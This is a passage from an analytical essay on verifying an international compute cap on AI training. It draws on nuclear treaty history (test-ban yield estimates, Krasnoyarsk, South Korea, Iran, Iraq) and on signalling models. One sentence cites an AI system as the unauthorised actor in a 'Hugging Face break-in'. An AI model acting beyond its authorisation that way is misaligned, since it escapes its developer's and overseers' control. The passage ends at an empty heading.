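The last three columns show how often A would accuse B. In the first row these are false alarms, and in the others they are correct detections. If A treats every reading above the cap as a violation, it will half the time accuse a party that trains right up to the cap. Moving the threshold to 66% cuts this false alarm rate to 5%. A would then miss most runs that exceed the cap by 7% but catch nearly all that exceed it by 30%.

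Whether that is a good trade-off depends on how much an extra 7% of computation would benefit B and how a false accusation would affect the agreement, neither of which can be determined statistically. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Decision framework for evaluating compliance with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty* took the same approach to Soviet nuclear tests. It combined the uncertainty in the data with the probability and significance of a violation and the value of responding correctly or incorrectly. A can also use a lower threshold for asking B to explain a reading, the mildest response to ambiguity that Baker and colleagues list.

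The chance of a false alarm grows with the number of checks. If B carries out twenty runs exactly at the cap and A uses the 66% threshold, there is a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. A should expect an occasional high reading from a party that uses its full allowance, and should look at the whole series before drawing a conclusion.

More readings will not correct an error that affects all of them in the same way. Suppose A worked out the relationship between power and utilisation on its own chips, and B's chips draw 50% more power for the same work. A would then measure B's run at 40% utilisation as 60%, just above the cap, every time. The United States made a similar mistake when it measured Soviet nuclear tests.

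### The Threshold Test Ban Treaty

President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. It limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) recounts that the American arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons and Nixon had proposed 100, but the US defence secretary insisted on at least 150. Stations outside the Soviet Union could have monitored compliance with any of these limits. Because designers cannot predict a bomb's yield exactly, the two sides also agreed to tolerate one or two slight, unintended breaches a year. Both observed the limit from 1976, although the US Senate did not approve ratification until 1990.

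*Seismic methods for verifying test ban treaties* divides monitoring into detecting an event, identifying it as an explosion and estimating its yield. At 150 kilotons, detection and identification were easy, and only estimating the yield was difficult. American analysts measured the magnitude of the P waves, the first seismic waves to arrive, and converted it to a yield using the formula m = A + B log q + bias, where m is the magnitude, q is the yield in kilotons, and A and B are constants derived from past tests. The bias term corrects for differences in geology between test sites.

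The constants came from American tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. Hot rock deep under Nevada absorbs much of the energy of seismic waves, but the rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan does not. An explosion of the same size therefore produced a stronger signal in Kazakhstan and looked larger than it was. American scientists had known about the problem since the 1960s. In 1965 they set off an 80-kiloton explosion called Longshot in Alaska, and the Nevada formula gave an estimate of 300 kilotons.

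After the limit took effect in 1976, the US Air Force's monitoring centre reported Soviet tests well above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration protested privately, and Moscow rejected the charge. In 1977 the centre's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the formula needed a bias correction, but recommended one only about half as large as the data suggested, to be relatively sure of not underestimating Soviet tests.

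Making only half the correction still leaves a large error, because magnitude rises with the logarithm of yield. For Longshot, it would have turned 80 kilotons into an estimate of about 155, which is above the limit. The panel was understandably cautious, but it should have applied that caution to the threshold for an accusation, not to the estimate. Anyone who read the estimate as a best guess and then added a safety margin was counting the same caution twice.

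Van der Vink and Paine report that from 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. The Geophysical Institute's *Nuclear Test Detection* reports that those who believed the Soviets were cheating claimed yields of 260 to 800 kilotons, whereas the seismologists Lynn Sykes and Ines Cifuentes concluded that the seven largest Soviet explosions from 1976 to 1982 were nearly identical and close to 150 kilotons. That is what one would expect from a country testing right up to a limit it respected. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, attributed the charges of cheating to a failure to allow properly for geology.

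Even with a better correction, about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests had central estimates above the 150-kiloton limit. The same methods put roughly as many American tests above it. Van der Vink and Paine point out that all the Soviet estimates were within the scatter expected from a country that complied.

American officials also misinterpreted the random error. They described seismic estimates as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95% of the readings of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. In 1987 a Defense Department official told the Senate that a test measured at 150 kilotons "may have, with 95 percent probability", a yield as high as 300. The congressional Office of Technology Assessment called such statements misleading in its 1988 report on seismic verification. A 300-kiloton test had less than a 1 in 40 chance of reading 150 or lower, and the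 chance of three such tests all reading that low was about 1 in 64,000. Random error was as likely to make a test look larger as smaller, so a cheater could not count on it. A cheater could exploit a systematic error that made its tests look smaller, but the known systematic error made them look larger.

The director of the US arms control agency made a worse mistake in 1988. He told Congress that Soviet violations were likely, on the grounds that the United States could not verify compliance beyond reasonable doubt. By that reasoning, A could accuse B of a forbidden run because A has no log for the fifth cluster.

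The Reagan administration wanted to use a different method, called CORRTEX. Technicians lowered a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb, and the speed at which the shock wave crushed the cable indicated the yield. The administration claimed accuracy to within a factor of 1.3. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that seismic methods would do about as well once the Soviet site had been calibrated with explosions of known yield. The treaty's original protocol provided for an exchange of such data, but only on ratification. The Senate held back partly because of doubts about the measurements, so the data that could have reduced those doubts were not exchanged until 1988.

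In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country measured an explosion at the other's test site. American newspapers reported that CORRTEX had put the American test in Nevada at between 155 and 163 kilotons. The State Department said the test conformed to the 150-kiloton limit, and the Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismic stations had measured 140 kilotons. The State Department's position was reasonable, since a method with an error factor of 1.3 can easily give such high readings for a test below the limit. Soviet tests with slightly high readings deserved the same benefit of the doubt.

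The dispute over large violations ended in 1990. By then, better knowledge of Soviet geology, new analytical methods and calibration at the test site had lowered American estimates of the yields of current and past Soviet tests, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test-Ban Treaty* (1990). The committee ruled out any major violation. New protocols gave each side the right to inspect tests above 35 kilotons on site and to take on-site yield measurements of tests above 50 kilotons. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the joint experiment's success with bringing about ratification that December.

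The committee could not determine whether the Soviets had slightly exceeded the limit a few times, because the record was consistent with both slight violations and full compliance. Even under the new protocols, the Soviets could test slightly above 150 kilotons without the United States knowing for certain. The Senate approved the treaty anyway. The committee doubted that slight violations had any military purpose, so the United States could accept the uncertainty.

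Van der Vink and Paine go further and argue that officials exaggerated the uncertainty to delay a complete ban on testing. Both favoured such a ban, but their argument has some support from a former Pentagon official, who wrote in 1988 that people inside the government saw CORRTEX's limitations as virtues. The method needs preparation at a known site, so it cannot find secret tests under a complete ban. The Senate committee thought the uncertainty justified negotiating stricter protocols. Both accounts could be true, since officials can use a real measurement problem for political ends.

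### Why better monitoring can reduce access

Calibration needed cooperation, and a state may refuse to cooperate even if it has complied. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) summarises an argument by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman that arms control is so rare because the access that lets one state check another can also reveal weaknesses to exploit in a later crisis. The problem is worst where permitted and forbidden work share a building, as they would in a large computing cluster. Hourly logs from B's fifth cluster might reassure A about the cap but also reveal how often B's chips fail, when its laboratories run experiments and how quickly it could move computing power to military work.

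Daley accepts that replacing inspectors with remote sensors and automated analysis can ease this problem, but argues that the same analytical tools also extract more secrets from data that once seemed harmless. B has to consider what A could learn from a log today and from a stored copy in five years. If B responds by releasing less, A becomes less certain. Opponents of the agreement in A's capital then cite that uncertainty to demand more intrusive checks, which makes B more afraid of espionage. A better monitoring system can therefore leave A with less access than a cruder one would have.

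Daley's chain is an argument about a hypothetical agreement, and the nuclear record supports only parts of it. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete test ban, and the United States asked for seven. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that required inspections. Under the later threshold treaty, however, uncertainty led to demands for more access, and the Soviets eventually agreed as the Cold War was ending. That timing probably mattered more than any improvement in seismology.

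To protect secrets, the 1990 protocols also let each host escort the visitors and examine their equipment, and required both sides to use devices that kept the instruments from collecting more than they should. The Senate committee still warned that Soviet intelligence would try to exploit the inspections. Daley wants AI agreements to take the same idea further, with monitoring systems that separate the evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected party check what the systems collected. He concedes that nobody has shown this would work against a hostile state.

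To check whether B's fifth cluster stayed within the cap, A needs only a trustworthy statement that no run on it exceeded 10^26 FLOP, not an hourly record. Such a statement would reveal little else. It is hard to make trustworthy because A would have to rely on the device that produced it without seeing the underlying data. Until trustworthy devices exist, A and B might use managed access, an inspection whose scope they negotiate to protect secrets unrelated to compliance.

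### When a fully kept cap stops working

Even if B eventually supplies the last log and A confirms that B has complied in full, the cap may still be failing at its purpose, because training methods keep improving. At the rate cited in the MIRI draft, a factor of three each year, B's run of 6.9 × 10^25 FLOP could after about four months produce a model that would have needed 10^26 FLOP when the agreement took effect. After a year, a run of the same size could produce a model that would originally have needed about twice the cap.

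Developers can also improve results without a new training run. Reasoning models use extra computation when they answer a question, working through intermediate steps or trying several approaches. As Daley notes, this extra computation can add new capabilities, and a cap on training does not limit it. B could use all five clusters to run one finished model and stay within its agreement with A.

A should therefore record separately whether B kept the cap and whether the cap still restrains what it was meant to restrain. Rapid improvement in B's models could be a reason to investigate, but it is weak evidence of cheating when lawful improvements would have the same effect. Accusing B of a violation because the agreed proxy is outdated would be another kind of false alarm.

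Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could prevent a given capability indefinitely, since chips will also become faster and more plentiful. They suggest using verification to watch the most advanced systems, so that states have time to prepare defences before the same abilities spread. If states need longer, they could limit chip production and perhaps large experiments on new algorithms, at considerable cost.

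A and B could instead lower the cap each year to keep pace with better methods, but this would make measurement much harder. If they divided the cap by three every year, it would fall to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP after three years. To rule out a hidden 100-day run of that size, A would have to account for 99.6% of the capacity of B's five clusters, compared with 88% at the start.

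## Reasons for a shortfall and the evidence each would leave

State A cannot rule out a forbidden run without the log for State B's fifth cluster, so A needs to know why B has not supplied it. There are at least eight possible reasons.

B may read the text differently, for example by arguing that a cluster used only for inference needs no log. It may lack the staff or software to produce one, or may be late. A laboratory or ministry within B may have misused the chips without the government's approval. B may be protecting a secret unrelated to the cap, such as permitted military work. It may be hedging, which means preparing to exceed the cap in case A is cheating. It may be openly withholding the log until A meets some demand. Or it may be hiding a training run above the cap.

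| Explanation | Concealment | Timing | Obligations missed | Behaviour once the gap is pointed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear text | Little; the party defends its reading | Whenever the disputed clause applies | Vaguely worded ones | Argues about meaning, then accepts a clarification |
| Lack of capacity | Little, apart from embarrassment | Persists until help arrives | Difficult ones, even where missing them brings no gain | Accepts help and improves |
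| Delay | None | The gap shrinks steadily | Those that need new laws, staff or equipment | Gives a schedule and keeps to it |
| Subordinate acting without authority | The subordinate deceives its own government too | Ends when the leaders find out | Those within one body's work | The government investigates and discloses more than it was asked for |
| Protection of legitimate secrets | Open refusal to show particular things | Begins when inspectors ask for access | Proof, while the limits are kept | Offers another form of proof |
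| Hedging | Hides preparations or keeps them barely legal | Follows signs that the other side may cheat | Those that lengthen breakout time | Offers to stop in return for reassurance |
| Open bargaining | None; the party announces the breach | Follows deadlines or the other side's actions | Visible ones that are easy to resume | Names a price |
| Covert evasion | Hides the act and invents a cover story | When monitoring is weak or the gain is large | Important limits, and the proof that would expose a breach | Denies it, then admits only what the evidence already shows |

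No single kind of evidence is enough to identify the reason for a shortfall. B might refuse to hand over the log to protect a legitimate secret or to hide a forbidden run, but if B only wants to protect a secret, it should welcome a way to prove compliance without revealing it. Lack of capacity is a more believable explanation if B also fails at tasks where it gains nothing by failing. If B produces every record except the one that could expose a violation, A should doubt that the cause is a shortage of staff.

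Several explanations can also be true at once. A late log might give a laboratory the chance to cheat, and a government that discovers the cheating might cover it up. A needs some idea of how often states break agreements on purpose before it can estimate how probable each explanation is.

### How often is non-compliance deliberate?

In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) argued that wilful violations are rare. They traced most apparent breaches to ambiguous language, limited capacity and the time that large social or economic changes take. They called these "defences" because a party acting in good faith can offer them as an excuse.

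They did not claim to have proved that states generally comply, and they thought nobody could, because there is no sensible way to count compliance. Iraq, for example, respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia but invaded Iran and Kuwait, which gives no clear compliance rate. They assumed a general tendency to comply because the assumption helps in designing better treaties. It also seemed plausible, since governments negotiate treaties to suit their interests and rarely have time to recalculate those interests afterwards.

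One shortfall attributed to limited capacity occurred under the Montreal Protocol, which restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Four years after it was signed, only about half the members had fully met the requirement to report their consumption of these chemicals. Most of the others were developing countries, and a group of experts concluded that they lacked the knowledge and technical skill to collect the figures.

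In a reply, *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accepted that compliance is usually high but questioned what follows from it. They imagine a school board member who counts mistakes at concerts. Orchestras whose rehearsals have been cut by 75% make no more mistakes than the others, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. But those orchestras may have switched to easier music. States also choose what to commit to, and a treaty that requires little will have a good compliance record with or without penalties.

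Downs and colleagues call the missing variable depth of cooperation, meaning how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. In their model, two states with tariffs of 100% agree to cut them, and each punishes cheating by suspending cooperation for a time. Two periods of punishment are enough to sustain a 5% cut, but a cut of about 37% needs permanent punishment, and no deeper cut can be sustained. The figures depend on assumptions about what states gain and lose, but the mechanism is more general. As the cuts deepen, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating.

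Many celebrated treaties look shallow by this measure. The SALT II arms agreement allowed the number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70%, roughly as both superpowers had planned. Downs and colleagues also cite research suggesting that the Montreal Protocol mostly codified cuts that polluters were already willing to make.

States have violated more demanding treaties in ways that have no innocent explanation. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, a Japanese cruiser and an Italian one were each 20% larger than announced. Lack of capacity does not explain building a ship that much too large. Rich fishing states could have monitored their own fleets, but saw little reason to restrain them when other countries' fleets would ignore the rules.

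Both camps cite oil tankers as evidence. From 1954 international rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, and captains widely ignored them. In 1978 the rules changed to require separate ballast tanks, which keep oil out of the discharged water, and compliance became almost complete. Chayes and Chayes stress that authorities could easily check for the tanks. Downs and colleagues point out that ports could also detain a ship without the right certificate, which would cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Both are probably right, since the threat of detention works only if inspectors can see the breach. Similarly, inspectors can more easily see a breach of a limit on chips than a breach of a limit on how a party uses them.

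Agreements that changed behaviour sharply and held without penalties would support Chayes and Chayes. So would evidence that clarification and technical help close most gaps in compliance. Downs and colleagues would expect enforcement to grow stronger as agreements become more demanding, and violations to cluster where parties gain from cheating. World trade supports their view. Members of the old trade regime, GATT, used its sanctions only once, but when they agreed on deeper commitments in the 1990s, they also made permission to retaliate almost automatic.

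The evidence from arms control is less clear. The treaties at the end of the Cold War made deep cuts without provisions for enforcement, which seems to favour Chayes and Chayes. Downs and colleagues discount these cases because the Soviet political system was collapsing, so Moscow may have made similar cuts without the treaties. That is reasonable for the Soviet Union, but if they explained away every such treaty this way, no evidence could count against their theory.

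A's interpretation of the missing log should depend on how much the cap restricts what B wants to do. An administrative failure is a natural explanation if B never wanted to train a model above 10^26 FLOP. But if the cap stopped B's most valuable project, a high compliance rate under easier treaties should not reassure A much. A cap strict enough to prevent dangerous training would presumably stop a project that somebody wanted to pursue.

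A can still use the method Chayes and Chayes recommend, whichever view of motives is right. A asks B for its reasons, checks them and removes each legitimate obstacle in turn. If the shortfall remains, B eventually has to comply or openly defy the agreement.

### South Korea's undeclared experiments

In August 2004 South Korea told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that scientists at a state research institute had enriched uranium with lasers four years earlier. The government said it had learned of this only in June 2004. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004), the experiments produced 200 milligrams of enriched uranium. South Korea said that about 14 scientists were involved and that only the institute's president had authorised the experiments.

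In South Korea, a subordinate body seems to have acted without authority. The Nautilus Institute's *South Korea's Nuclear Mis-Adventures* reports that a South Korean nuclear research institute kept an experiment from its own ministry until late June 2004, apparently because it thought it could conceal such a small amount of material. The government declared the work about two months later, then gave inspectors access to scientists, records and dismantled equipment.

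The government's earlier conduct fits less well. It refused IAEA requests to visit the laser centre in December 2002 and April 2003. It allowed a visit in March 2004 but no environmental sampling, and it still said that the laser programme used no nuclear material. Officials may have believed what the institute told them. But that same month the government admitted that scientists had separated plutonium in 1982, so it already had reason to distrust such assurances.

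The IAEA had found traces of that plutonium in 1997. The agency raised the matter in 1999, but South Korea acknowledged the experiment only after a second set of samples confirmed the finding. Its official inventory for May 1982 had listed the fuel as still inside the reactor, although scientists had removed and dissolved it. The declaration of August 2004 was also incomplete. Inspectors uncovered more uranium processing themselves, and South Korea disclosed an older enrichment experiment after the IAEA used public information to ask about it.

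South Korea's history gave further grounds for suspicion. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Probes Seoul's Nuclear Program* reports that the country had run a nuclear weapons programme before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975 and had dropped it under American pressure. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Pattern Seen in S. Korea* cites people familiar with the investigation who said that researchers had tried to block inspections and cover up evidence.

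Still, a continuing weapons programme is a poor explanation for such tiny quantities. The plutonium experiment involved about 0.7 grams, less than a ten-thousandth of the 8 kilograms that the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a bomb, and the agency found no sign that the undeclared work had continued. Most likely, scientists hid their experiments from the government, and officials defended the institute for longer than they should have. It is hard to say how much those officials knew.

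The IAEA's board called the failure to report a matter of "serious concern" but welcomed South Korea's cooperation, noted that the quantities were small, and did not call for penalties (IAEA, 2004). *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (Global Issues, 2009) argued that the IAEA treated Iran far more harshly for similar experiments, which used 8 kilograms of natural uranium metal compared with South Korea's 3.5. Whether or not that comparison is fair, A should ask whether it would accept B's excuse from a state it disliked more, or reject it from an ally.

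### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles. Each side could build new early-warning radars only along its borders, facing outwards, because a radar in the interior might help direct a nationwide defence. In 1983 the United States spotted a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia (*Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*, Los Angeles Times). It stood about 700 kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east across Soviet territory.

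Moscow said the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed, but Washington did not believe it. CIA's *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*, a press report of the time, describes the suspicion that the Soviet Union was preparing to defend its whole territory against missiles.

Soviet officials knew that the radar broke the treaty. Katayev (1986), a Communist Party defence official, wrote in an internal note that the radar contradicted Article 6 because it faced inwards. He added that Moscow had given the Americans numerous explanations involving space, but he described the radar's purpose as covering the north-eastern direction of attack, which is early warning.

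The Soviet Union seems to have built the Krasnoyarsk radar in a prohibited location to save money. Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019) quotes two former Soviet arms control experts, who wrote that the economic case was decisive. A legal site in the far north, such as Norilsk, had harsh weather and no infrastructure to support construction. The defence minister and the General Staff preferred Krasnoyarsk, and space tracking was the cover story.

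The Americans were right that the Soviet Union had knowingly broken the treaty and lied about it, but probably wrong about what the Soviets hoped to gain. Two insiders may have wanted to make the decision look harmless, but Katayev's private note supports their account. If A catches B lying about the fifth cluster, A will have good evidence of a deliberate breach, but will still have to find out whether B was training a forbidden model or avoiding an expensive obligation.

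Earlier American silence may have encouraged the violation. Chayes and Chayes report speculation that the Soviet Union had tested the rule by placing other radars up to 400 kilometres from the border. Some observers thought the lack of an American reaction contributed to the choice of Krasnoyarsk. The United States also tested limits by covering missile silos during construction, although it had promised not to obstruct satellite monitoring. *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, 2000) reports that most of the other American complaints about the treaty fell into grey areas, and that the two sides wrote agreed statements to settle several of them.

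After the cover story failed, Moscow tried to trade its compliance for concessions. In National Security Archive's *Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*, a memo of November 1987, six senior officials proposed to stop work at Krasnoyarsk if the United States did the same at a radar in Britain that Moscow considered illegal. As a last resort, they would dismantle the equipment if both sides promised not to leave the treaty for ten years. Washington insisted on demolition without conditions. In a statement after a treaty review in August 1988, published by Federation of American Scientists (1988), it accused Moscow of linking any correction to "unacceptable demands". By then pride was also an obstacle. In Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post*, an ambassador said the dispute had become a matter of "face", with Washington determined to extract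 an admission that Moscow was determined not to give.

Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze finally admitted the violation in October 1989. He said that the leadership had needed time to learn the whole truth and implied that the military had misled it, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989). That may be true of the first years after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985, but it is a weak excuse for the later ones, since Shevardnadze had signed the 1987 memo. The defence minister had backed the original decision, so it was not the work of some obscure department.

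Over six years, Moscow moved from covert evasion over one radar to open bargaining, and finally to blaming subordinates. A should date each piece of evidence about B, because an offer made after discovery is better evidence about the leaders who made it than about the original decision.

### Iran's announced departures

Iran's conduct from 2019 is the clearest case of open bargaining. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on uranium enrichment in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored its sanctions. A year later, Iran announced that it would abandon its commitments in stages, about 60 days apart, unless the remaining parties delivered the promised economic benefits.

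In July 2019 Iran exceeded the deal's 300-kilogram limit on its stock of enriched uranium, and days later the 3.67% limit on enrichment. After further steps, in January 2020 it renounced the last limit on the number of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Iran announced the steps in advance, IAEA inspectors continued to verify its activities, and the government said it would return to compliance if it got its sanctions relief. It argued that the deal allowed it to stop meeting its commitments if sanctions returned, but the European parties rejected that justification.

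Every column of the table supports the same interpretation, but the breaches were still harmful even though Iran made them openly. Enriching more uranium put pressure on Europe and also shortened the time Iran would need to make material for a bomb, so it served as both a bargaining tactic and a hedge. Iran could reverse the buildup by shipping uranium abroad, but its engineers would keep what they had learned from running better centrifuges. In February 2021, Iran also reduced inspectors' access, which made its later conduct harder to judge.

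While Iran was announcing these steps, the IAEA was asking it to explain uranium traces at sites it had never declared. Those questions concerned older activities and a separate safeguards agreement. A state can be open about one obligation while hiding something about another. So if B announces that it is withholding the fifth log in protest, A still has to check for a sixth cluster.

### Iraq after 1991

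Iraq's record looked like covert evasion, and at first it was. After the Gulf War, Security Council Resolution 687 required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles under international inspection. Iraq declared only part of what it had, and in the summer of 1991 it secretly destroyed much of the rest without keeping full records. It concealed its biological weapons programme until 1995 and released many documents after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had overseen the weapons programmes, defected that August.

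By then Iraq had given up most of what the inspectors were looking for but could not prove it. The United States and its allies invaded in 2003, and investigators afterwards found no stockpiles of the banned weapons.

In *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer describes Iraq's predicament as that of a state that has cheated, wants to stop, and must decide how much of its past to reveal. A full confession proves that it lied and may bring more punishment, but a partial one leaves gaps that inspectors will read as signs of continuing violations. Iraqi leaders doubted that honesty would end the sanctions, so they had little reason to risk it. Braut-Hegghammer also finds that once they had decided to cooperate with inspectors, they struggled to make their own officials do the same. Fear and disorder in Baghdad can account for much of the behaviour that a popular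 rival theory explains as Saddam keeping the world guessing to deter Iran.

In 1993, Chayes and Chayes suggested that Iraq's repeated retreats in confrontations with inspectors might show that persuasion was working. The retreats brought disclosures, but each one also exposed an earlier lie, which made Iraq's later denials harder to believe even when they were true.

A state that fits the last row of the table may therefore still be cheating, or it may be hiding only past violations, because in both cases it would admit only what the evidence already shows. To tell these cases apart, A would have to look for new activity, such as fresh purchases or recent work by the same specialists, and give less weight to gaps in old records. A should also consider the penalty B would face if it confessed. If that penalty would be the same as for a continuing violation, B's silence about the past is weak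 evidence that it is still cheating.

### Applying this to AI

Of the reasons parties fall short of treaties, unclear text applies most easily to AI agreements, as the dispute about GPT-5.3-Codex showed. Unclear text is a bigger problem when a party judges its own compliance. While developing missile defences in space, the Reagan administration set up a legal unit to check each test against detailed internal rules, and on that basis declared that it was complying with the ABM Treaty. Chayes and Chayes observe that the rules were secret and that no Soviet lawyer had approved them. An AI company that decides privately whether its model has crossed one of its own thresholds is asking outsiders to trust it in a similar way.

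Lack of capacity is not a plausible reason for a large developer's missing logs, since a company that can coordinate 20,000 chips can presumably record when they were running. It more plausibly explains a failure to protect model weights against a determined foreign state. Governments may have less capacity than the companies they supervise. Iraq bought from suppliers in the United States and West Germany for its nuclear programme, even though Chayes and Chayes thought those countries were among the most willing and able to control such exports. Similarly, B's government could sincerely intend to keep a compute cap and still miss a violation by a laboratory on its own territory.

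The subordinate might be an AI system, as in the Hugging Face break-in, so an agreement on AI has to account for breaches that no person ordered. The developer would still be responsible for its safeguards.

Governments may also choose not to check whether their companies comply. Downs and colleagues attribute most violations of GATT to pressure from domestic industries, and argue that leaders deliberately kept penalties low enough that they could sometimes give in to that pressure. AI companies would probably lobby for the same leniency under a compute cap. An inspector might find that a ministry in B avoids asking the country's most valuable company difficult questions, but find no government plan to cheat.

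The nuclear comparison is weakest on physical evidence. Inspectors in Seoul found traces of plutonium 15 years after the experiment, and the direction the Krasnoyarsk radar faced was visible from space. A finished training run leaves no lasting trace in the chips. Logs, power records and witnesses may survive, but B controls the logs and records and has influence over the witnesses.

The size of a violation is also harder to interpret for AI. The IAEA could treat South Korea's milligrams as minor because physicists know roughly how much material a bomb needs, but nobody has a comparable figure for AI. As training methods improve, a small forbidden experiment might contribute more to a dangerous model than a large run.

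Questioning also takes time. The Soviet Union argued for six years about a radar, but the delay did the United States little harm because the radar never went into operation. B's fifth cluster, by contrast, could complete a training run at the cap in about four months. If A needs six months to work through B's excuses, the model may be finished before A knows which of them was true.

If B then regretted the run and deleted the model, it could show inspectors an empty disk but could not prove that it had never made a copy. It would be in much the same position as Iraq after 1991.

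## What the kept part of a promise reveals

State B has handed over usage logs for four of its five clusters, but State A can infer almost nothing from them about whether B is secretly training a forbidden model. B would need only one cluster to do so, and would gladly hand over the logs for the other four.

Economists and political scientists study this problem as signalling, which concerns how one party can learn what another intends when the other may have a reason to mislead it. They call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it, whether it is true or false. Cheap talk can be useful between parties who want the same thing, such as two drivers deciding who goes first. It is much less useful to A, because B would say that the fifth cluster was idle whether or not it was. A needs a costly signal, an act that reveals intent because a party with other intentions would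 not find it worthwhile.

### Sunk costs and tied hands

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways for leaders to make a signal costly. They can sink costs by paying at the start, for example by mobilising troops. Or they can tie their hands with a public commitment, so that voters or other domestic audiences will punish them if they back down. Under the compute cap, B would sink a cost by stripping out the fast links that let its chips train a large model together. It would tie its hands if its president promised parliament that B would never exceed the cap.

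In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. The model concerns threats, and voters can usually see whether a leader has carried out a threat. By contrast, B's voters may never learn that their leader broke a promise not to train an AI model in secret, and some of them might be pleased if they did.

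Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* adds two more mechanisms, installment costs and reducible costs. A party pays installment costs over time, as B would if it agreed to host and fund resident inspectors every year. A party pays reducible costs at the start but can recover them later, depending on what it does. For example, if B replaced its training chips with more expensive ones built only for inference, it could earn back the difference by selling inference services. Quek tested all four mechanisms in experiments and found that each can make a signal more credible when the costs are high, and that reducible costs can do so even when they are low.

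The political scientist Robert Jervis drew a different distinction, between signals and indices, in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). Signals get their meaning from an understanding between the parties, so a liar can send them as easily as an honest party. Indices are acts or facts that observers believe are tied to the sender's real abilities or intentions. B's declaration is a signal, and the power B's fifth cluster draws is an index. But Jervis warned that once a party knows which indices others are watching, it can try to manipulate them. For example, B could run customers' queries on the fifth cluster when A is most likely to be measuring.

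### A model with two kinds of party

A small model with illustrative numbers shows when keeping an obligation is informative. B is either sincere or an exploiter, and A cannot tell which. A sincere B wants the agreement to last and values it at 10. An exploiter gains 6 if A trusts it now, because it can then cheat later. Keeping the easy obligation, naming clusters that satellites can see anyway, reduces B's payoff by 1. Keeping the hard obligation, giving up its most valuable training project, reduces it by 8. Either type gets nothing if it keeps neither obligation.

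| What A requires before it trusts B | Sincere B's net gain | Exploiter's net gain |
|---|---|---|
| The easy obligation | 10 − 1 = 9 | 6 − 1 = 5 |
| The easy and the hard obligation | 10 − 9 = 1 | 6 − 9 = −3 |

If A trusts any party that keeps the easy obligation, B will keep it whether or not B is sincere. So if A initially thought B was 50% likely to be sincere, A should still think so afterwards. If A also requires the hard obligation, only a sincere B will find it worthwhile to comply, so compliance shows that B is sincere.

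When A demands both obligations, an exploiter may still keep the easy one in the hope that A will settle for less. This breaks even for the exploiter when the chance that A settles is one in six. But if A trusts B more than one time in five after B keeps only the easy obligation, a sincere B also does better by skipping the hard one. A then learns nothing from the omission, because neither type would keep the hard obligation. An inspecting party that has accepted missing logs for years should be slow to treat the next missing log as proof of bad faith.

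With these gains, the hard obligation separates the two types as long as the loss from meeting it is more than 5 and less than 9. This range is fairly narrow, and it assumes that the loss is the same for both types. Suppose the exploiter had no training project planned for this year, so that it would lose only 4 by meeting the hard obligation. It would lose 5 in total and gain 6, so it would pass A's test and A would trust it. Or suppose a sincere B did secret military work in the same building, so that the inspection needed to prove the project had stopped raised its loss to 12. It would refuse, and A would suspect it although it had no intention of cheating.

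A may also not know how much B gives up by keeping the hard obligation. Suppose A thinks B is equally likely to give up 3 or 8, whatever B's type. A sincere B keeps the obligation in both cases, and an exploiter keeps it only when it would give up 3. If A started at 50%, seeing B keep the obligation should raise its estimate that B is sincere to only 67%. B can take advantage of A's uncertainty by exaggerating its sacrifice. For example, a government that was going to cancel a project anyway will be tempted to present the cancellation as a concession.

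The model fails completely if the exploiter has more to gain than the sincere party. If secret training could give it a decisive military lead, an exploiter might value A's trust at 12. Any sacrifice large enough to deter it would also deter a sincere B, who values the agreement at only 10. This seems a serious possibility for AI, where one reason for a cap is how valuable the forbidden models would be.

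A's best option in that case is an obligation that would hurt a cheater more than an honest party. If an inspection revealed only whether a large run had taken place on the fifth cluster, a sincere B would lose little, but an exploiter would lose its secret project and its reputation. The obligation doesn't have to be painful for an honest party. Accepting an easy but reliable check puts a party's own cheating at risk, which a large sacrifice may not do.

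### Reassurance between states that distrust each other

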